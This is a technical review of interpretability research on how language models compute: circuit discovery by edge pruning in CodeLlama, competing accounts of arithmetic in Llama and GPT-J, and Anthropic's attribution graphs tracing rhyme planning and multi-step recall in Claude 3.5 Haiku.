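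In an ordinary transformer, every component in a layer reads the same residual stream, so the software can't change what one of them receives from an earlier component without changing it for the others. Edge pruning therefore stores each earlier output separately and computes a new sum for each component, which takes a lot of memory.

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

loss = divergence from the full model + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

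where s is the share of connections removed so far and t is the target. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training, so that the penalty grows while s lags behind t. The researchers raise the target gradually, and for CodeLlama they took it to 1.2, an impossible value, because runs tend to settle somewhat below the target. Random noise in the masks pushes them towards 0 or 1. Each component also has a mask of its own that can switch off all its outgoing connections. Without it, the search had trouble removing enough of them.

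After training, the software rounds every mask to 0 or 1, so that each connection is either kept in full or removed. It sets the cut-off so that the share of connections kept equals the average mask value before rounding.

On GPT-2 small, edge pruning took 46 minutes for the 200 examples and reached a divergence of 0.25 with the same share of connections removed. It also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs. These are the only cases where the correct circuit was known in advance, and the networks had only two and three layers.

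### Two prompts, two circuits

The task is Boolean Expressions, from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A typical item is "((not not True) and False) or True", which is true because anything joined to "True" by "or" is true. The benchmark has only 250 such items, so Bhaskar and colleagues generated 3,840 for training and 3,070 for testing. Each has three to six occurrences of "True" or "False", with brackets nested up to three deep.

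The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B with two prompts. One prompt told the model to evaluate the expression as true or false, and the other gave three solved examples instead. The researchers pruned the model once for each prompt, which produced two circuits. They then tested each circuit, and the set of connections the two share, on both prompts.

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
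|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.5% | 90% | 79% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.5% | 91.25% |
| Shared by both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.5% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's connections and comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own prompt. Each does less well on the other's prompt, especially the instruction circuit, which falls almost 15 points short of the full model when the prompt contains examples.

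The 653 shared connections make up 63% of the instruction circuit and 45% of the other circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one connection on average. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that one mechanism explains a large part of the model's performance with either prompt, and that each prompt also needs additional components. This inference is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much the additional components differ.

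Edge pruning doesn't find the same circuit every time. When the researchers ran it on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points per task, the circuits were about equally faithful, but a typical pair shared only 50 to 70% of their combined connections. For the two CodeLlama circuits, that figure is 35%. The lower overlap suggests a real difference between the prompts, though some of that difference could be chance because there is only one circuit for each. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes this kind of variation to incomplete circuits. If either of two connections is enough, a search that rewards small circuits will tend to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the starting point.

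Another difficulty is that patching detects only differences between a clean prompt and its corrupted version. If the corrupted prompts changed only the expression, the search had no basis for keeping connections that process just the instruction or the examples. The circuits would then mostly show how the model evaluates the expression, which is probably what the instruction prompts and the example prompts have most in common.

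### Where the circuits disagree with the model

The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of expressions, yet its accuracy is only 2.75 points lower, so it must get some expressions right that the model gets wrong. The published figures imply that, with the instruction, the circuit repeats at least 92% of the model's right answers but at most 80% of its wrong ones. The examples circuit, on its own prompt, repeats at least 94% of the right answers and at most 69% of the wrong ones. Some of the shared mistakes will also be due to chance, since "true" and "false" are the only sensible answers.

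In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured this directly on smaller models. They reran edge pruning on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task and obtained circuits of 256 to 268 connections. When they filled in the missing connections with values from another prompt, the circuits matched the model's average logit difference almost perfectly (a faithfulness of 1.00). The circuits reproduced 93.7% of the model's correct choices but only 17.6% of its errors.

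Errors tend to occur when the model only slightly prefers one answer over another, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. This narrowed the gap between how well the circuits reproduced errors and right answers on several other tasks, but on the Mary and John task a gap remained for every circuit they tested. Many of the errors come from parts of the model that the circuits leave out. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to Wang and colleagues' original circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

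GPT-2 small makes very few errors on that task, while CodeLlama gets 18% of the expressions wrong when given the instruction. The 1,041 connections don't explain at least a fifth of CodeLlama's mistakes.

### Why a small circuit is not yet an explanation

Like ACDC, edge pruning only finds a circuit, and people still have to work out what its parts do.

CodeLlama-13B could evaluate an expression from the innermost brackets outwards, or it could rely on shortcuts. For example, an expression ending in "or True" outside all brackets is always true, and one ending in "and False" is usually false. Either procedure might need about a thousand connections and reach 80% accuracy, so a circuit's size and accuracy don't show which one the model uses. To find out, researchers would have to locate where the model stores the value of a bracketed expression, change that value, and check whether the answer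 changes to match, as Wu and colleagues did with price limits in Alpaca.

A single circuit for the whole task may also combine several procedures. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems by the number of digits in each operand and ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B by importance for each kind of problem. The rankings fell into roughly five groups, and accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 points when the longer number came second instead of first. Sun reports that the consistency of these rankings also predicts how well models generalise on Boolean expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues did not look for separate circuits for short and long expressions or for shallow and deep ones.

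Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one small region of the circuit found with examples, involving two heads. In "True and False", L8 H16 attends from "and" to the token before it, "True". L10 H24 attends from "False" back to "and", and its values include what L8 H16 wrote there. The position of "False" could then hold both truth values and the operation that joins them. They suggest that the two heads together compute the result.

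The attention pattern is the same when the left-hand side is a long bracketed expression, whose value the model may not have computed by layer 8. The researchers therefore hypothesize that the model assumes a value for the bracket, carries on with the next step, and checks the assumption later. It could then do in parallel what a person would do in sequence. They say this hypothesis needs further experiments. Even their simpler claim goes beyond the evidence, because attention patterns show how the pieces could come together but not which component combines them.

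Each CodeLlama run used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, to find one circuit. The whole project used around 5,000 GPU-hours. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest starting with a fast gradient method to reduce the computation. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them, and they recommend checking any finding on the full model.

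### Later methods for models of this size

Newer methods have mostly reduced the computation needed by searching for components instead of connections. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, heads and individual neurons in one run. This works for Llama 3.1 8B on a single 40 GB processor. On the Mary and John task, their search removed 91% of that model's heads but only 28% of its MLP blocks.

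Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind this saving doesn't show which of the remaining parts exchange information. On GPT-2, their circuit for the Mary and John task had about the same accuracy as the one from edge pruning (95.8% against 95.2%), but it matched the model's probabilities less closely, with a divergence of 0.47 against 0.17. They didn't make this comparison on Llama because of the computation required.

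*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses backup heads, which distort the results of any method that scores parts individually. Its method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads and learns which sets do the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. While patching, it can hold some later heads at their normal values so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching of each group makes the backup name movers seem more important than the main ones, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14. Holding later heads fixed reverses the order, with effects of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main name movers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, JuntaLearner did better than gradient methods on measures of how necessary and how task-specific the chosen heads are. It ranks only attention heads, not MLPs or connections.

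*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) makes a much larger claim, reporting circuits in models up to Llama-70B. The method first learns features that approximate the MLPs' computations and uses gradients to estimate how strongly those features influence one another. It then groups related features into clusters, uses a second neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit, and checks the result by ablation. For addition modulo 113, where the sum wraps round to 0 at 113, the Llama-70B circuit has 347 features and 8,923 connections and reportedly keeps 82% of the model's accuracy.

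This result warrants caution. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that the method omits attention heads, that its features leave 15 to 20% of the variance in activations unexplained, and that the validation may be circular. The ablation tests rely on the circuit being complete, and a feature can seem necessary because removing it disrupts the computation in an unrelated way. The second network must also be trained on known circuits, which are scarce.

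The paper reports the circuits' accuracy only as a share of the full models' accuracy, which it doesn't give. A high share means little if both circuit and model perform at chance. GPT-2 small's circuit supposedly keeps 97% of the model's accuracy, but the model is very unlikely to manage addition modulo 113 without special training. One table gives the time for the 70B model as 28,400 seconds, or about eight hours, while another gives 28.4 hours. The paper also states that earlier circuits came only from models with fewer than a billion parameters, but its reference list includes two counterexamples, the Chinchilla study and the edge pruning paper. It lists the wrong authors for the edge pruning paper.

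There are few independent checks of these methods at this scale. Zhang and colleagues and Haider and colleagues both reran edge pruning, but on GPT-2, so their results don't confirm or refute the CodeLlama circuits. Haider and colleagues list the same running times for edge pruning and the gradient method that Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so these are probably not new measurements. Bhaskar and colleagues have released their code, so anyone with enough processors can repeat the experiment. Uddin and colleagues provide their code only on request.

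## How models of 6 to 8 billion parameters do arithmetic

Outside researchers have barely checked the CodeLlama circuits, but several groups have studied how models answer short arithmetic problems, such as "226-68=", without writing out steps. Some of the groups studied the same models. They largely agree on which parts of a model do the calculation and in what order, but they describe the calculation very differently, some as a large collection of memorised rules of thumb and others as trigonometry.

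### How the operands reach the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", with numbers up to 300. They patched the output of each attention block and MLP, at each token, from one question into another, and scored each patch as

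effect = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ],

where r is the answer to the first question, r′ is the answer to the second, and P and P* are their probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is large when the patch moves the model from its own answer to the other one.

The effects were concentrated in the first MLP at the two numbers, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. The late MLPs could be carrying either the operands (the numbers to be added) or the result. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component between these questions should still affect the model's output if the component carries operands, but should do almost nothing if it carries only the result.

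In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the model, at the last token, account for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when the two prompts being compared have different answers, but only 4.4% when the answers are the same. The attention layers with the largest effects are much the same in both cases. So attention brings the operands to the last token, and the MLPs there turn them into a result. The MLP share falls similarly in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, from 33–43% to 5–8%. *All for One* (2025) also locates mental arithmetic at the last token.

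The late MLPs matter much less when there is nothing to calculate. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important neurons for sums written in digits were also among the top 400 for sums written in words. The overlap with the top neurons for repeating a number was 22 to 23%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

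Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on sums with three operands, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The model's late MLPs showed little activity on these sums before fine-tuning and more afterward. But the model already used those MLPs for arithmetic with two operands, so fine-tuning may have extended an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

### Many weak votes for one answer

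This leaves open how the late MLPs compute the result from the operands. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons to find out. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

A neuron here is one entry in the long vector to which an MLP expands its input. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and

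MLP output = sum over neurons of (activation × output vector).

A neuron therefore has a condition that activates it and a fixed effect on the residual stream when it is active.

In Llama 3 8B, attention heads copy the operands to the last token, as Stolfo and colleagues had described. Head 21 in layer 16 copies the first number, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second, and head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards.

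Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the later layers. They found that 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high when they replaced the others' activations with averages. Their measure of faithfulness compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit of any token, so it can be close to 1 even when another number has a slightly higher logit.

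Plots of a neuron's activation for every pair of operands often showed regular patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a digit in a certain place, or to two identical operands. Some respond to only one operand, and these mostly pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer's logit directly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator to at least one such pattern. It counted a match when at least 60% of the prompts that should activate a neuron were among those that activated it most. The researchers chose these patterns by looking at the plots, so the 91% depends partly on their choice.

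The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. In the table below, the range rule comes from the neuron in layer 24. The other three rules are of kinds the study found, but the equal votes of 0.5 are invented.

| Rule that fits 226 − 68 | Vote for 148 | Vote for 155 | Vote for 158 | Vote for 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
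| Tens digit of the result is 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total added to the logit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Every rule also favours a wrong number, but 158 is the only number that all four favour. This makes it just 1.6 times as probable as 155, so a confident answer requires many more rules. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

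They tested it with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they set all the neurons for a given rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums that fit the rule, and by less on other sums. In the second, they worked out which rules should apply to each sum and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in copies saved during training.

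The second test is more convincing because it predicts which neurons a particular sum needs, but it doesn't show how those neurons detect the conditions they respond to. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must already have some information about the result. The operands' sizes could give it a rough range, but detecting the last digit or a remainder requires more precise information.

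### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models represent the numbers being added. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these correctly, respectively.

In GPT-J, the residual stream at a number changes in two ways as the number grows. Part of it moves roughly along a straight line, and part of it repeats, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10, and proposed that

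stream at number a = C · [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ],

where the matrix C, which they fitted by regression, turns these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix. Here four circles share one line, so the shape is a generalised helix.

To test the fit, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix for the right one. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer, and repeated the test with the real stream, its nine main directions of variation, and a polynomial in place of the helix. The table gives the rise at the best layer in GPT-J.

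| Task | Real stream | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real stream. It also works for numbers left out of the fit, but fails when the researchers shuffle the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix directions from the stream hurts addition about as much as removing the whole stream at that token. The Alpaca search was open to the objection that a flexible search can find a pathway the model doesn't use. That objection is weaker here because the regression is fitted to reproduce the model's activations, not to change its answer.

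On the tasks in the last three rows, the nine main directions do better than the helix, so the model must store something about numbers that the helix formula leaves out.

### Adding numbers as angles

A number's position on each circle is an angle, like that of a clock hand, and adding two angles gives the angle for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the "Clock" algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had proposed it to explain how small transformers do modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues later gave it that name. Here is the procedure for 47 + 38:

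| Period | Angle for 47 | Angle for 38 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | About 85 |

With a period of 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 85 into 84 or 86. With a period of 10 they are 36° apart, and with a period of 2 they are on opposite sides of the circle. So the long period gives the rough size and the short ones give the last digit. All four angles are the same for 85 and 185, so the model needs the straight-line part to tell these apart.

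A model could in principle add numbers by representing them along a straight line, but the representation would have to be extremely accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that explained 99.7% of the variation in the number representations they tested. Using that line to add gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the operands to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into logits for the answer. This agrees well with what Stolfo and colleagues found in the same model. When the two prompts they compared had different answers, the late MLPs had the largest effects in layers 19 and 20. When the answers were the same, the small remaining effect peaked in layers 14 to 18, where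 by this account the MLPs still read the operands.

The way the MLPs combine the helices is still unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

but they could not isolate that calculation. They are also cautious about Llama 3.1 8B. Its operands fit a helix, but a helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last token than in the other two models. They think it likely that Llama uses a modified procedure, perhaps because its MLPs have an extra multiplication step.

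GPT-J's mistakes partly fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are 10 too low and 28% are 10 too high. Answers that are 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that they don't come from failing to carry a one. Numbers that differ by 10 have identical angles for the periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model can easily output the wrong one when it turns the sum into a token. A slight general bias toward smaller numbers would explain why the errors are more often too low.

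### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama 3 8B, divides earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic camps. Kantamneni and Tegmark fall on the opposite side from Nikankin and colleagues, but the two groups' own evidence supports more similar accounts than this division implies.

Nikankin and colleagues call the idea that models represent numbers with waves "only a partial view", because many rules that use these waves, and other kinds of features, also contribute. Several of the neurons they describe are periodic. One in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B responds when an operand leaves remainder 2 after division by 5, and another in the first MLP responds to numbers ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied about 1% of GPT-J's neurons. With all the others set to their averages, these were enough for the model to complete 80% of prompts. They modelled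 the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of waves in the operands a and b and their sum, a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

A neuron that promotes answers ending in 8 can also read the circle with period 10. The helix describes the information that neurons read and write, and the heuristics describe when each neuron is active and which answers it promotes.

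Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found much more direct evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had fitted the Clock account least well. Using distributed alignment search, they could change either operand separately just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, they could no longer do so cleanly but could change the result. They traced the addition to 28 of that MLP's neurons, about 0.2%. These neurons fall into separate groups, each of which calculates the sum for one period and writes it to the matching circle. This narrows down the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, although in a different model.

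Llama uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To answer "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the names of the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving round it. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Patching from the month question into an ordinary sum made it answer 14. For some questions that Llama gets wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, patching showed that it had often calculated the right sum but failed to convert it.

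The patches into ordinary sums raised the probability of 14, but also of 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it answers questions about months, because the sums are always small. The periods they found, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same angles on every circle.

Some disagreement remains about how much these waves explain. A sum of enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range of numbers, so calling a neuron periodic explains something only if a few waves are enough. With only Kantamneni and Tegmark's few waves, GPT-J loses a quarter of its performance. A single circle is also unlikely to describe neurons that respond to identical operands or to a narrow range of numbers. Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times stronger than usual to steer Llama's answers, which suggests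 that later layers also use other information.

The two original studies also tested GPT-J under different conditions. In one, with operands up to 99 and an instruction to output only a number, it got 80.5% of additions right. In the other, Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300 and no instruction, and it got 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right. They analysed only the problems it got right, which may not be typical. In 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open question.

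### Other models and operations

Nikankin and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Llama 3 70B. A few heads carry the operands to the last token, probes can read the answer there from layer 39 of 80, and removing the neurons that match a sum lowers accuracy more than removing other neurons. They did not test for a helix, so it is unclear whether the 70B model also adds with separate groups of neurons for each period.

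*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of models. Changing the activity of the units circuit changes only the last digit of the answer. This fits the findings in Llama 3.1 8B, since the angles for the periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on a number's last digit. Anthropic's researchers describe a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku between the rough size of the answer and its last digit.

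Evidence from Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that also takes images, fits the helix account less well. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer to a sum. Swapping the activations along these directions between prompts made the model give the other prompt's complete answer 69 to 86% of the time. The 11 directions that most resemble waves accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

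Part of the reason may be that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama treats any number below 1,000 as a single token. Of the 22 directions, nine affect the digit that Gemma is about to write. The other 13 hold information about the whole number for use in later digits. If the answer is 52 and researchers replace the values along those 13 directions with values from a prompt whose answer is 57, Gemma should still write "5", but followed by "7" instead of "2". In such tests, the second digit changed as predicted 77.6% of the time. Ministral 3 14B gave the same overall results.

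Juan and colleagues took these measurements in layer 43 of 48, close to the output. A model could add with circles in its middle layers and then convert the result into a form suited to writing digits, so the 23% doesn't rule out a helix in Gemma's earlier layers.

They also compared typed arithmetic problems with images of such problems. When the operation was the same, directions found for one kind of input recovered on average 53.2% of the effect on the other. This rose to 91.4% after a single rotation and rescaling, so Gemma represents changes in number with much the same geometry for text and images, but along different directions. Switching between addition and subtraction mattered less, since with the same kind of input, directions found for one operation recovered 77.3% of the effect on the other without any adjustment.

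Multiplication is less well understood. It needs more than three times as many heads as addition in Llama 3 8B, and in GPT-J the helix recovers only 66% of the effect of the real stream when the model multiplies by 1.5. Llama 3 70B still gets 99% of products right when the operands are at most 300 and the answer is a single token. But *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested a broader set of calculations and found that models answering with little or no written reasoning add very well but multiply and divide poorly. Models that reason at length do better, but they use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

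## What feature-level tracing found in Anthropic's Claude models

Nikankin and colleagues could describe a neuron in Llama 3 8B with one simple rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", partly because they recorded its activity only on arithmetic prompts. Across all kinds of text, a neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads often have more than one function too. For example, one head in the Llama-7B box circuit belongs to three of the circuit's four groups. Researchers can therefore trace where information travels through a circuit made of such parts without learning what the information is.

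Researchers at Anthropic therefore switched from studying heads and neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents one recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of Texas. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't say exactly how they compare in size with Llama-3-70B or Chinchilla. Haiku is the smallest Claude model, followed by Sonnet and Opus.

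### Sparse dictionaries

Neurons probably respond to many things because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. It can give each concept a direction instead of its own neuron and let the directions overlap, which causes little confusion as long as only a few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reproduced this overlap in networks small enough to understand fully.

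A sparse dictionary is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover these directions. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set it out, the dictionary calculates

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec · z + b_dec

where h holds the activations at one place in the model, z lists how active each feature is, and h′ is an attempt to rebuild the activations from the features. The W and b terms are learned, and f prevents negative values. The list z is often 32 or more times as long as h, but training pushes nearly all its entries to zero on any given token, which encourages each feature to stand for one specific thing. To find out what that is, researchers read the passages on which the feature is most active and check which output tokens it makes more likely. Unlike the search on Alpaca, a dictionary doesn't need anyone to propose the variables in advance, although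 people still have to interpret what it finds.

Anthropic's researchers extracted features from a one-layer transformer in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. When they held Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at an unusually high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, known as "Golden Gate Claude". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, presents the later tracing work as a follow-up to it.

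The bridge experiment showed that a feature can change what a model writes. But a dictionary for a single layer doesn't show what activated the feature or what the feature activates next, and many active features have no effect on the answer.

### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Two papers from March 2025 traced how features connect to form circuits. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

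The method uses a type of dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary dictionary rebuilds the activations it reads, but a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, features that read from one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

predicted output of MLP n = sum over layers k ≤ n of (W_k→n · z_k)

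Here z_k lists the features that read from layer k, and W_k→n turns them into a contribution to layer n. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. Researchers replace the MLPs with its predictions to get a replacement model, which they can describe using features instead of neurons.

The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at the original model's values for that prompt. The input to every feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and researchers can calculate each contribution exactly. If a Texas feature receives 3.0 from Dallas features, 0.8 from features for "state" and 0.4 from error nodes (invented numbers),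 its total input is 4.2, and the Dallas features account for 71% of it.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. Software removes the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For instance, they might combine a dozen features related to Texas into one "Texas" node.

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing features in Claude itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically and don't test it. Effects on later features could contradict the graph, but they put most weight on changes in what Claude writes.

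### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both a route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct one. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital" because it raises the logits of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin".

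The effects of the interventions largely matched the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened those for Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California where Texas had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and added the California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". Similar replacements worked for places that are not US states, but the features for some of these places had to be added more strongly. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

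This is good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer. It is slightly weaker evidence for two separate steps, because "Sacramento" is also the answer to the prompt that supplied the California features. The result would look the same if those features already contained some of the answer. The lookback test on Llama-3-70B avoided this problem because the predicted answer was wrong for both prompts. Anthropic's researchers returned to the problem in 2026 with later models.

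### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that starts with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

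Features for the sound of "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for possible rhymes at the line break, including "rabbit" and "habit". These rhyme features feed into the features that make the model write "rabbit" seven words later, and they also influence the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which helps set up the phrase "like a starving rabbit".

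Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The model already had "habit" as an alternative, without the researchers supplying it. Suppressing both rhymes and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This worked even when the word didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote a second line ending in "a lone white rabbit". The experiment shows that the features can control how a line ends, but not how often the model uses them this way without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the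 others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

### Adding two numbers along parallel paths

For "36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and another near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

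Both paths resemble what researchers found in open models. The "bag of heuristics" splits addition in much the same way with its range and last-digit rules, as does the helix with its long and short periods. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup table because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

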